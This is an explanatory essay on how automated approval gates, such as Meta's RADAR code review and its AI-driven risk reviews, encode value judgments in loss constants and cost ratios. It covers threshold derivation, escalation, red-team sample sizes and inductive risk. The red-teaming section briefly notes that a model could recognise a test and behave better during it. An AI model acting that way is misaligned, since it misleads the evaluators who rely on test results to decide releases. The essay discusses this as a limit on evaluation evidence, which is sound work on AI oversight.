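# Loss constants in automated AI approval: who sets them and whose values they encode

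## How an automated approval gate turns evidence into a decision

An automated approval gate is a rule, usually a piece of software, that uses evidence about an AI system, an update or an action to approve it, hold it, or escalate it to a human reviewer. Technology companies use such gates to decide which code changes and product features go live. AI developers set similar rules for whole models in their safety frameworks, and the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, screens the agent's individual actions. The evidence is never complete, so every gate makes some mistakes, and its designers have to decide, openly or not, how bad each kind of mistake would be. The gate's loss constants are the numbers that express this judgment, and they determine how much risk the gate accepts.

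### One case, from submission to decision

Suppose the makers of a photo-sharing app want to add an AI feature that suggests new friends to users, including teenagers. The product team submits a description of the feature, test results, the code and answers to some standard questions. From this evidence, the gate estimates the probability that the feature is unsafe, where "unsafe" covers whatever harms the gate's designers chose to look for. It then compares the estimate with a fixed limit, called the threshold. If the estimate is 4% and the threshold is 2%, the gate either holds the feature, which sends it back to the team, or escalates it to a person who can look more closely. If the estimate were 1%, the feature would reach users without any further check.

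The same example supplies the basic vocabulary. The figures in it are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False approval | Approving something that is in fact unsafe | The feature goes live and shows teenagers' accounts to predatory strangers |
| False hold | Holding back something that is in fact safe | A harmless feature waits six weeks |
| Escalation | Passing the case to a human reviewer, which has a cost of its own | A privacy specialist spends an afternoon on the feature |
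| Base rate | The share of submitted cases that are in fact unsafe | 3 in every 100 features would do harm, so the base rate is 3% |
| Threshold | The probability of being unsafe above which the gate no longer approves | 2% |
| Loss constant | The number a gate assigns to one kind of mistake | $500,000 for a false approval (C_FA), $10,000 for a false hold (C_FH) |
| Cost ratio | R = C_FA / C_FH, how many times worse a false approval is than a false hold | $500,000 / $10,000 = 50 |
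| Third party | Someone whom the decision can harm or help, but who is neither the firm nor its customer | A person with no account, whose number the feature finds in a user's phone |

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a gate because it depends on the base rate of unsafe features. If only 3% of features are unsafe, a gate that approves everything is right 97% of the time but lets through every unsafe feature.

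Working gates usually have more stages than this. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RADAR, a gate for changes to Meta's source code, handles a change written by an AI tool. RADAR first applies fixed rules: the change must come from an approved source and must not touch certain kinds of code, such as code subject to financial-reporting controls. A machine-learning model then scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident, a failure in the live service. In one part of the company, the change passes this stage only if it ranks among the safest 20% of changes, or the safest 50% if its source has a clean record. Finally, a language model reads the code and must find no sign of risk and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If the change fails at any stage, RADAR escalates it to a human reviewer. If it passes every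 stage, it goes live after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Meta built the gate because escalating a change takes up scarce reviewer time. The number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents accounting for more than 80% of the growth, and the share of changes that reviewers reached within 24 hours fell. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the codebase.

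### The same evidence at different prices

Two people read the same forecast of a 20% chance of rain. One is going for a short run and goes without a jacket. The other has to move a borrowed piano on an open trailer and postpones it. They agree about the weather but decide differently because rain would do the runner little harm and could ruin the piano.

Gates differ in the same way. Two firms can receive identical evidence about the friend-suggestion feature and reach the same 4% estimate. If one treats a false approval as fifty times worse than a false hold and the other treats it as ten times worse, the first will stop the feature and the second will approve it. This is because the ratio of these two losses determines the threshold for a gate designed to minimize expected loss.

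Meta has applied different blocking limits to the same model's risk scores. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta used an earlier version of the code-risk score during "code freezes", periods when it limits changes to its live systems. On ordinary days, Meta blocked no changes based on the score. At weekends, when few engineers are on duty to repair a fault, it blocked the riskiest 5% of changes. It blocked the riskiest 10% when a fault would have a medium impact on users, and 50% at times of very heavy use, such as Black Friday. A developer whose change was blocked could wait, rework it, or ask managers for an exception.

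Abreu and colleagues also used past data to test how many severe faults each limit would have caught. Blocking the riskiest 10% of changes would have caught 27.9% of them, and blocking the riskiest 50% would have caught 84.6%. The strictest setting therefore blocks five times as many changes to catch about three times as many faults. Meta accepts this tradeoff around Black Friday but not on a normal weekday, even though the code under review may be exactly the same.

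### Meta's automated risk reviews

Separately from RADAR, which examines code, Meta reviews whether new product features could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. The legal background to this process is a 2012 agreement over Meta's handling of personal data, which put the company under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. In 2019 Meta paid $5 billion for violating that agreement and accepted stricter privacy controls, with independent audits every other year until 2039, as Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* recounts. Human assessors did almost all of the product reviews, and no update could go to Meta's billions of users until they had approved it.

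In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, from internal company documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system. The decision would list the areas of risk and the requirements the team had to meet, and the team itself would verify before launch that it had met them. Manual review would remain for some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but it would no longer be the default, and product teams would decide whether to use it. Users in the European Union might see less of the change, because decisions about products and data there would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

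A former Meta executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny meant higher risks, and that "negative externalities of product changes" were now less likely to be caught in time. Negative externalities are harms to people other than those making the decision, so the executive expected the gate to produce more false approvals and other people to bear much of the harm. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic to automation because people can only review so much in a given time, but wanted human checks on it.

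Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. It gave much the same answer to Burleigh (2025), in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, without confirming or denying the details of NPR's report. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He did confirm the questionnaire and the instant decision. By his account, the software applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and refers anything that it flags or that the rules do not cover to people.

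The two sides describe nearly the same mechanism and disagree about what to call it. When people write a rule and software applies it to a particular launch, people have decided the general case, but possibly nobody has looked at that launch. Much then depends on the step that sorts cases into low-risk and other, which is itself a gate. This step relies on answers from the team that wants to launch, and if it wrongly classes a harmful feature as low-risk, the feature goes out without expert review. A later audit can find the error, but the feature may already have done harm. A "low-risk" case can still involve a serious subject. NPR's documents showed Meta considering automation in AI safety, youth risk and violent content, and Sherman listed AI governance and youth protection among the first areas for the new process.

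Meta has since carried out the plan, and in October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff in a memo that technology could now handle many routine risk decisions, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), drawing on the New York Times, reported that AI reviews low-risk updates and people audit them afterwards, while people still review products with high or novel risk. Radical Compliance noted that the published parts of the memo mention an "automated process" and not AI, so older kinds of software may account for part of the change.

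By March 2026, Meta was turning its privacy review into a company-wide "Risk Review" with AI "at its core", as Protti (2026) announced in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. In most cases the AI does a first pass, which includes filling in documents, finding the requirements that apply and scanning proposals for problems, and experts check its work. Manual work is meant to be the fallback. Protti reports more consistent safeguards and better outcomes but gives no rate of false approvals or false holds, so outsiders cannot test the claim.

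Meta's *Privacy progress update* explains how the rules arise. The company reviews about 1,800 products, features and data practices a month against hundreds of reusable internal requirements. When those requirements don't cover a new product, senior experts decide the case, and Meta turns their decision into a requirement for later cases. A single judgment about acceptable risk can therefore apply to many later launches that those experts never saw.

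Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) make a related point about AI models in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. They argue that a model trained on Meta's past reviews would reproduce the old approval threshold and a habit of pushing harm onto users. Their argument assumes that the system learns from past approvals, whereas Sherman describes rules that people write. But written rules can also preserve an old threshold if people base them on past decisions.

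### Thresholds and checklists in place of costs

None of these descriptions includes a statement such as "we treat a harmful launch as fifty times worse than a needless delay". This is typical, since most gates in use consist of thresholds and checklists and include no explicit losses for wrong decisions.

RADAR has a threshold for each source of changes, and each organisation within Meta can adjust its thresholds to suit its "risk appetite". One organisation has in effect switched off the risk score for changes by bots and relies on the language model's review. Adams and colleagues report that Meta also relaxed a limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which the gate's approval rate was about 60%. Changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. However, RADAR selects changes that already look safe, so a large gap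 would be likely at either limit, and Adams and colleagues do not present it as a causal estimate. Whether 50% is the right limit depends on how much harm an incident does compared with a delayed change, and the paper does not quantify either.

A checklist hides the loss constants more thoroughly. An unmet requirement stops the launch however great the losses from delay, and a harm that no requirement mentions doesn't affect the decision.

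Meta's gate for advertisers comes closer to a stated price. Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham found in internal documents that Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged likely scammers below that threshold higher rates as a penalty. Fortune (2025), summarising the Reuters reporting, adds that Meta capped the revenue it would give up to act against suspicious advertisers at 0.15%, or about $135 million. Meta answered that the documents "present a selective view", according to AdNews's *Reuters: 10% of Meta ads are scams*. The cap limits only Meta's own loss from enforcement and doesn't put a figure on the money users lose to fraud.

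In most cases, anyone who wants to know a gate's loss constants has to infer them from its behaviour, and a published threshold may not be enough. RADAR's 50% threshold is a rank, so it fixes how many changes can pass but not how likely they are to cause an incident. The riskiest change that passes could have one chance in a thousand of causing an incident or one in a million, so the same threshold could fit very different cost ratios.

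Finding the numbers would also not show whose losses they include or who chose them. Meta (2025), in an account of its code-risk score, lists the interests at stake as user experience, advertisers, the business and its engineers' productivity. The list omits people who use none of Meta's products, so a cost ratio built from it could be very high and still exclude their losses. The Information's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* cites an internal post under which product teams, instead of privacy teams, now have the final say over which privacy risks are acceptable. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch.

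## The cost matrix and the threshold it fixes

A cost matrix is a table with a row for each decision a gate can take and a column for each state the submission may really be in. Each cell holds the loss from that combination. In the simplest version, correct decisions have a loss of zero and the two loss constants fill the other cells.

| Decision | Submission is safe | Submission is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
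| Approve | 0 | C_FA |
| Hold | C_FH | 0 |

Given the probability p that the submission is unsafe, this table determines which decision by the gate minimizes average loss.

### Deriving the threshold

Approving leads to the loss C_FA with probability p, so its expected loss is p·C_FA. Holding leads to the loss C_FH with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)·C_FH. The gate should approve when the first is no larger than the second:

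p·C_FA ≤ (1 − p)·C_FH

Collecting the terms in p on the left gives p·(C_FA + C_FH) ≤ C_FH. Dividing both sides by C_FA + C_FH, and writing R for C_FA / C_FH, gives the rule:

approve when p ≤ 1 / (1 + R)

For the friend-suggestion feature, a false approval costs $500,000 and a false hold costs $10,000, so their ratio R is 50 and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the estimate is 4%, the expected loss is $20,000 for approving and $9,600 for holding, so the gate holds the feature. If the estimate is 1%, the expected losses are $5,000 and $9,900, so the gate approves it.

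| Cost ratio R | Threshold | The gate approves if the chance of harm is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,001 |

The base rate does not appear in the formula because p already reflects it. The same test result gives a higher p where unsafe submissions are common. A gate that counts votes instead of estimating a probability has to account for the base rate separately. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied panels of language models that vote to approve or reject. They found that the number of approvals to require depends on the costs, the base rate, each model's error rates and how often the models err on the same cases. Across 174,384 votes from 28 models, a voting rule fitted to the costs cut the average loss by about 16% compared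 with a simple majority. Most of the gain came from taking the costs into account.

The formula also assumes that p is accurate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in the estimate moves the effective threshold by the same amount and raises the expected loss. The bias does the most damage when R is high. If a gate with R = 100 underestimates every risk by one percentage point, it approves submissions with a true risk of up to 2%, as if R were about 49. With R = 1, the same bias moves the threshold only from 50% to 51%.

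Sampling noise also affects how high an estimate should be before approval. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive the same threshold for factories, where engineers approve a production process if its output stays well enough within specification. Engineers usually estimate this from 20 to 50 parts and approve the process if the estimate reaches the required value. Under Jiang and Yang's approximations, this rule is best only when R = 1. The estimate should exceed the requirement by about 1.3 standard errors (the usual measure of sampling noise) when R = 10, and by about 2.3 when R = 100. An AI developer that compares a noisy test score directly with a pass mark is also treating the two mistakes as equally bad, perhaps without meaning to.

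### Escalation as a third action

Escalation adds a row to the matrix. Let c be the cost of a review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right, so that escalating costs c whether the submission is safe or not. Escalating beats approving when p is above c / C_FA, and it beats holding when p is below 1 − c / C_FH. The gate escalates when p is between these two values, approves when p is lower and holds when p is higher.

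The best-known version is Chow's rule, from 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates for two classes. It treats both errors as equally costly, so the band is symmetrical. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the gate escalates at probabilities between 20% and 80%. A safety gate usually needs the version for unequal error costs, which Hu (2011) sets out in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* In that version, the band exists only if the review cost c is less than C_FA·C_FH / (C_FA + C_FH), which is about $9,800 for the friend-suggestion feature.

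| Cost of a review | Approve | Escalate | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | up to 0.1% | 0.1% to 95% | above 95% |
| $5,000 | up to 1% | 1% to 50% | above 50% |
| $9,000 | up to 1.8% | 1.8% to 10% | above 10% |
| $10,000 | up to 2% | never | above 2% |

If a review costs $500, a feature with a 1% chance of doing harm goes to a human reviewer, whereas a gate that could only approve or hold would approve it. The lower edge of the band is c / C_FA, so which submissions go live without review depends on the cost of review but not on the cost of delay, C_FH. A shortage of reviewers, like the one that led Meta to build RADAR, raises c, so riskier changes go through without review even if nobody has changed their mind about how bad an incident would be.

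Reviewers also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers a junior AI agent that can pass a task to a more reliable senior one. A junior agent that has finished its work should escalate when its confidence is below q − γ/L, where q is the probability that the senior agent is right, γ is the cost of escalating, and L is the cost of an error. If the senior agent is right 95% of the time and escalating costs a tenth as much as an error, the junior agent should escalate only when it is less than 85% confident. A reviewer who is no more accurate than the gate is never worth consulting.

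A language model that can escalate has some threshold of this kind even if nobody chose it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and asked whether to act on it or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, both from the same developer, and neither model size nor architecture predicted it. The models tested are small or older, so the figures will become outdated.

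Telling a model the costs did not reliably correct its threshold. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, the share of its decisions that were best at that ratio rose only from 62% to 64%. The share reached 79% when the model could also reason at length before deciding. Training the model to write out the expected-cost calculation raised the share to 100%, but it fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure and the model made one up. A firm that writes its cost ratio into a prompt therefore still has to check that the gate's decisions follow it.

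### Elkan's conditions for a sound matrix

So far, correct decisions have had a cost of zero. In practice, a safe feature earns money when it goes live, and an unsafe one wastes its team's time even if the gate stops it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general case, where all four cells can hold any number, positive or negative.

Elkan begins with two "reasonableness" conditions. Holding a safe submission must cost more than approving it, and approving an unsafe one must cost more than holding it. If a matrix breaks only the first condition, the best policy is to hold everything. If it breaks only the second, the best policy is to approve everything, however strong the evidence of harm. A product team could produce this second kind of matrix by counting the revenue from a launch and leaving out the harm.

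When both conditions hold, the threshold is a / (a + b), where a is the extra cost of holding a safe submission instead of approving it, and b is the extra cost of approving an unsafe submission instead of holding it. This is the earlier formula with C_FH defined as a and C_FA as b. If an unsafe launch costs $500,000 but stopping it still costs $10,000 in wasted work, the right value for C_FA is $490,000.

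Multiplying every entry in the matrix by the same positive number doesn't change any decision, because it only changes the unit, as in a switch from dollars to cents. Adding the same number to every entry doesn't change any decision either. For example, a $2,000 processing fee charged on every submission goes into all four cells and cancels out of both differences.

Scaling and shifting can turn one correct-decision cell into 0 and one error cell into 1, which leaves two free numbers. Decisions, however, depend only on the threshold, which is a single number. For example, one matrix might have 0 for approving a safe submission, 1 for holding it, 50 for approving an unsafe one and 0 for holding it. A second matrix might change the last two entries to 60 and 10. No scaling or shifting turns one matrix into the other, but in both a is 1 and b is 50, so the threshold is 1/51. This is why Elkan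 says that a two-by-two matrix has only one degree of freedom for decisions. People who disagree about the dollar cost of an incident can still agree on the threshold if they agree on R.

With escalation there are two thresholds, and setting them requires both R and the cost of review relative to the cost of an error. Hu counts six cost terms in the full version and shows that some are redundant, so many different sets of costs produce exactly the same decisions. This limits what anyone can infer about a gate's costs from its behaviour, as discussed in a later section.

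#### The German credit matrix

Elkan's last requirement is that all entries use the same baseline, and a well-known dataset of German loan applicants breaks it. The dataset comes with this cost matrix:

| Decision | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Approve the loan | 5 | 0 |

The 5 and the 1 are measured from different baselines. The 5 is the principal a bank loses by lending to a defaulter, compared with its position before the decision, while the 1 is the profit it misses by refusing a good customer, compared with the position it would have reached by lending. A bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries in the "refuse" row should be equal.

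Elkan shows the error with two groups of four applicants. The first group contains one applicant for each cell of the matrix. The bank loses 5 on the defaulter it approves, earns 1 on the good customer it approves, and neither gains nor loses on the two it refuses, so its assets fall by 4. In the second group, all four receive loans and repay them, so the bank gains 4, a difference of 8 from the first group. The published matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

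The corrected matrix has 0 in both "refuse" cells, 5 for approving a defaulter and −1 for approving a good customer. Its totals are 4 and −4, which differ by 8 as they should. The threshold is unchanged because a is 1 and b is 5 in both matrices, so the bank should still lend if the probability of default is at most 1/6. The mistake added 1 to both entries in the "would repay" column, and adding the same amount to a whole column does not alter the choice between the rows. But the mistake does distort the totals, so it would mislead a bank that used the matrix to compare two years with different numbers of good applicants.

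Other baseline errors do change decisions. Suppose an analyst counts the same profit twice, as a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and as a gain of 1 for approving one. The difference a is now 2, and the threshold rises from 1/6 (about 17%) to 2/7 (about 29%). A firm makes the same mistake if it counts a feature's revenue both as a benefit of launching and as a cost of delay. Even the corrected matrix covers only the bank's money, not any loss to the applicant.

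#### Costs that vary from case to case

A single value of R may not suit every submission. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should approve a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is at most about 15%, but a $1,000 payment only if it is at most about 4%. The bank should therefore refuse some large payments that are probably legitimate.

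In *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, Turney lists other reasons the cost of an error varies, including whom it affects and when it occurs. One remedy is to divide the cases into classes and give each its own matrix, although this is only approximate where costs vary continuously. Meta applies the same idea informally by setting stricter limits on code changes at weekends and around Black Friday.

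### Cost ratios and error ratios

A cost ratio of 10 fixes the gate's threshold, but it does not mean the gate will make ten false holds for every false approval. Legal scholars have argued over this confusion for decades. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Many later writers took the remark as a guide to how sure a jury must be. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula gives a conviction threshold of 10/11, or about 91%.

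That calculation is sound as a statement about costs. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) makes the calculation explicitly and sets the ratio by the severity of the punishment an innocent person would suffer. On an illustrative scale, a 30-year sentence for murder gives a ratio of 10 and a threshold of 10/11, and lighter punishments give lower thresholds.

DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that a 91% threshold for conviction can produce any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, not just ten to one. It can even produce more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. The ratio depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on what share of defendants are guilty.

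The same thing happens with an approval gate. In the invented example below, a gate with R = 10 and accurate probabilities applies the same 9.1% threshold to two batches of 1,000 features.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Features the gate approves | 900, each with a 1% risk | 900, each with a 5% risk |
| Features the gate holds | 100, each with a 50% risk | 100, each with a 90% risk |
| Expected false approvals | 9 | 45 |
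| Expected false holds | 50 | 10 |
| False holds per false approval | 5.6 | 0.2 |

The gate makes the best decision on every feature in both batches, given R = 10. In the first batch it makes more than five false holds for each false approval, and in the second, more than four false approvals for each false hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* adds that these are only expected numbers, and the actual errors in any batch may differ.

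An error ratio is also a poor target because a gate can reach it by making more errors. If a gate makes 20 false approvals and 100 false holds, its operator can reach a ratio of ten false holds per false approval by holding another 100 safe features at random. DeKay concludes that probability thresholds are sound and that the mistake is aiming for a particular error ratio. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) also calls it ill-conceived to set the standard of proof using Blackstone's ratio of errors.

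Some scholars still start from Blackstone's ratio. Pi, Parisi and Luppi, in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, treat the ratios judges have stated as estimates that a court could use to calculate a numerical standard, and they urge courts to include the result in jury instructions. This is defensible if the judges meant that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, but not if they meant that it should happen a tenth as often. Blackstone's sentence fits either reading. Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court was clearer in 1970, when he wrote that the standard of proof should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors.

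Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, regards DeKay's argument as unrefuted but wants to drop probabilities and judge policies by counts of right and wrong verdicts. One example compares a policy that yields 1,300 wrongful acquittals and 385 wrongful convictions with another that yields 1,572 and 101. Cullerne Bown says the law has no rule for choosing between them. A cost ratio provides one if correct verdicts count as zero. The second policy produces 284 fewer wrongful convictions and 272 more wrongful acquittals, so it is better for anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is at least as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A firm can compare two gates in the same way without aiming for any particular ratio of errors.

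### How much testing a cost ratio demands

A high cost ratio lowers the threshold, so the firm needs stronger evidence to get p below it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much testing this takes for an AI model. In red-team tests, people or programs send a model prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Developers often cite a test with no harmful responses as evidence that a model is safe to release.

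Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model is unsafe and responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 100 with the hypothesis that it is acceptable and responds harmfully to 1 in 200. An unsafe model gives a clean response to a single prompt with probability 0.99, and an acceptable one with probability 0.995. Each clean response therefore multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.99/0.995, which reduces them by about half a percent.

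The approval rule is to release the model when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to R. With R = 100 and even odds before the test, the clean responses must cut the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 915 prompts. If harmful responses are rarer, each clean response is weaker evidence, and the number of prompts needed rises in proportion.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean prompts needed, R = 10 | Clean prompts needed, R = 100 |
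|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The number of prompts required depends far more on the harm rate than on the cost ratio. Raising R from 10 to 100 doubles the number, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 would increase it by only half, but each tenfold fall in the harm rate multiplies it by ten. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, has 520, and the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. Suites of this size can support a release decision about fairly common harms but not about rare ones, however well the model performs. For a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the number required exceeds the 100,000 prompts that Kaur takes as a practical ceiling, so a developer would need other kinds of evidence.

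These figures depend on several assumptions. The table assumes even starting odds that a model is unsafe. If only 3% of comparable models were unsafe, the first entry for R = 100 would fall from 915 to about 225. The table also assumes that an acceptable model sometimes responds harmfully. If it never did, about 460 prompts would be enough, because the two hypotheses would be easier to tell apart. Finally, the table keeps R at 100 as the harm becomes rarer, which makes sense only if the rarer harms are more serious.

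Other assumptions are likely to make the table too optimistic. The calculation treats prompts as independent, but test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model tends to respond to these in similar ways. In Kaur's example, with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the test carries only about 29% of the information that the same number of independent prompts would. By this rough correction, a test that needed 915 prompts would need more than 3,100. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will meet in use, and that the rule for scoring a response as harmful stays fixed. If a model recognises the test and behaves better during it, a clean result can be very weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

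Better tests can reduce the numbers sharply. Suppose a skilled team's full attempt to break a model succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 9, and three independent failed attempts cut them by a factor of 729, more than enough for R = 100. Kaur offers these success rates only as an illustration. To use the method, a developer would have to measure the team's success rate against models known to be unsafe and estimate its success rate against acceptable ones, but few developers report even the first figure.

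### When the costs are known only as a range

Often nobody can give a single value for R, because experts disagree or the costs change with circumstances, but a range is still useful. If R lies between 10 and 100, the threshold lies between about 1% and 9%. For any R in that range, the gate approves a submission with a 0.5% risk and stops one with a 20% risk. The disagreement affects only submissions with a risk between about 1% and 9%.

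Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, propose a method for choosing one rule when several cost matrices are plausible. The method calculates each candidate rule's total cost under every matrix, then chooses the rule whose largest total is smallest, hence "minimax". In the invented example below, a firm has three possible limits for its gate and two experts with different matrices. Expert A puts a false approval at $500,000 and a false hold at $10,000, so R is 50. Expert B puts them at $100,000 and $20,000, so R is 5.

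| Limit | False approvals | False holds | Cost by A's matrix | Cost by B's matrix | Larger cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 200 | $3.0 million | $4.2 million | $4.2 million |
| Middle | 5 | 80 | $3.3 million | $2.1 million | $3.3 million |
| Lenient | 15 | 20 | $7.7 million | $1.9 million | $7.7 million |

The strict limit is best by A's figures and the lenient one by B's, but minimax selects the middle limit. If a third expert put both costs lower than B did, the firm could ignore that matrix, because it could never produce the largest total. Wang and Tang prove that, however many matrices there are, the minimax rule is either the best rule for one of them or the minimax rule for some pair. The firm therefore needs to check only single matrices and pairs.

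Minimax requires actual costs in a common unit, whereas a single known matrix requires only R. If the firm rescales each expert's matrix so that a false hold costs 1, neither expert's preference changes. But the largest totals become 300 for the strict limit, 330 for the middle one and 770 for the lenient one, so minimax now selects the strict limit. Wang and Tang warn that this kind of rescaling makes totals from different matrices impossible to compare.

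Li and Hai suggest finding the range of costs over which each rule stays optimal. In the example, the middle limit is the best of the three for any R between 6 and 40, so a firm that is confident R lies between 10 and 30 can adopt it without settling the exact value. The firm can also assign probabilities to the possible costs, as Turney notes. If the uncertainty about costs is unrelated to whether a given submission is safe, the firm can use the average C_FA and the average C_FH in the formula.

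*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids stating error costs by limiting how often the system may decline to decide. For a gate, this would mean capping the share of cases that go to reviewers. A cap is easier to agree on than error costs, but it still trades reviewers' time against errors at an unstated rate.

Minimax has its own weakness, because its result depends heavily on which matrices people include. If a third expert in the example put a false approval at $5 million and a false hold at $10,000, the strict limit would have the smallest worst case, at $12 million, and the other two experts' views would no longer affect the choice.

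## Is a loss constant a value judgment?

The threshold formula takes the cost ratio R as given. Testing a submission changes p, the probability that it is unsafe, but it cannot settle whether a false approval is ten or a hundred times as bad as a false hold. Philosophers of science have debated this problem since the 1950s under the name inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Their debate is mostly about scientists, but it also applies to approval gates, because approving a feature means acting on the hypothesis that it is safe.

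### Rudner's argument

In the 1930s and 1940s, philosophers tried to keep cultural bias out of science by separating discovery from justification, as Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. Only reason and evidence were supposed to count in justifying a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values are part of justification too:

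1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. No evidence ever makes a hypothesis certain.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments whenever they accept or reject hypotheses.

In Rudner's factory examples, the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

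People often adopt a standard of evidence without thinking about mistakes. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, describes a student who uses the usual 5% significance level only because they learned to run the test that way. The 5% level still trades one kind of error against another, but the trade reflects the values of whoever set the convention, perhaps long ago. An engineer who copies a limit from another team's gate is in the same position. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, therefore define the values implicit in a threshold as those that would justify it, whether or not they motivated anyone. This fits Rudner's purpose, which was to analyse what accepting a hypothesis involves, not what scientists think about while doing it.

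Another objection, which Kaivanto and Steel attribute to Isaac Levi, is that only scientific values, such as simplicity and explanatory scope, should determine how much evidence is enough. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, examines a similar possibility, that an ideal scientist who calculates the expected benefit of every choice could count only scientific benefits and ignore effects on the outside world. Dressel concludes that nothing forces this scientist to make an ethical judgment, although in some cases the scientist should.

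This response to Rudner's argument doesn't work for gates, because a gate exists to control what reaches users, and the value-free ideal for science that Dressel examines does not extend to real-world applications. Rudner's argument is therefore more secure for gates than for science.

### Value judgments inside the estimate

In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they accept or reject a hypothesis. As Kaivanto and Steel summarise it, these include whether to record a doubtful growth as a malignant tumour and whether to assume that a chemical is harmless below some dose. Each choice can be wrong, and each makes some errors in the final conclusion more likely than others.

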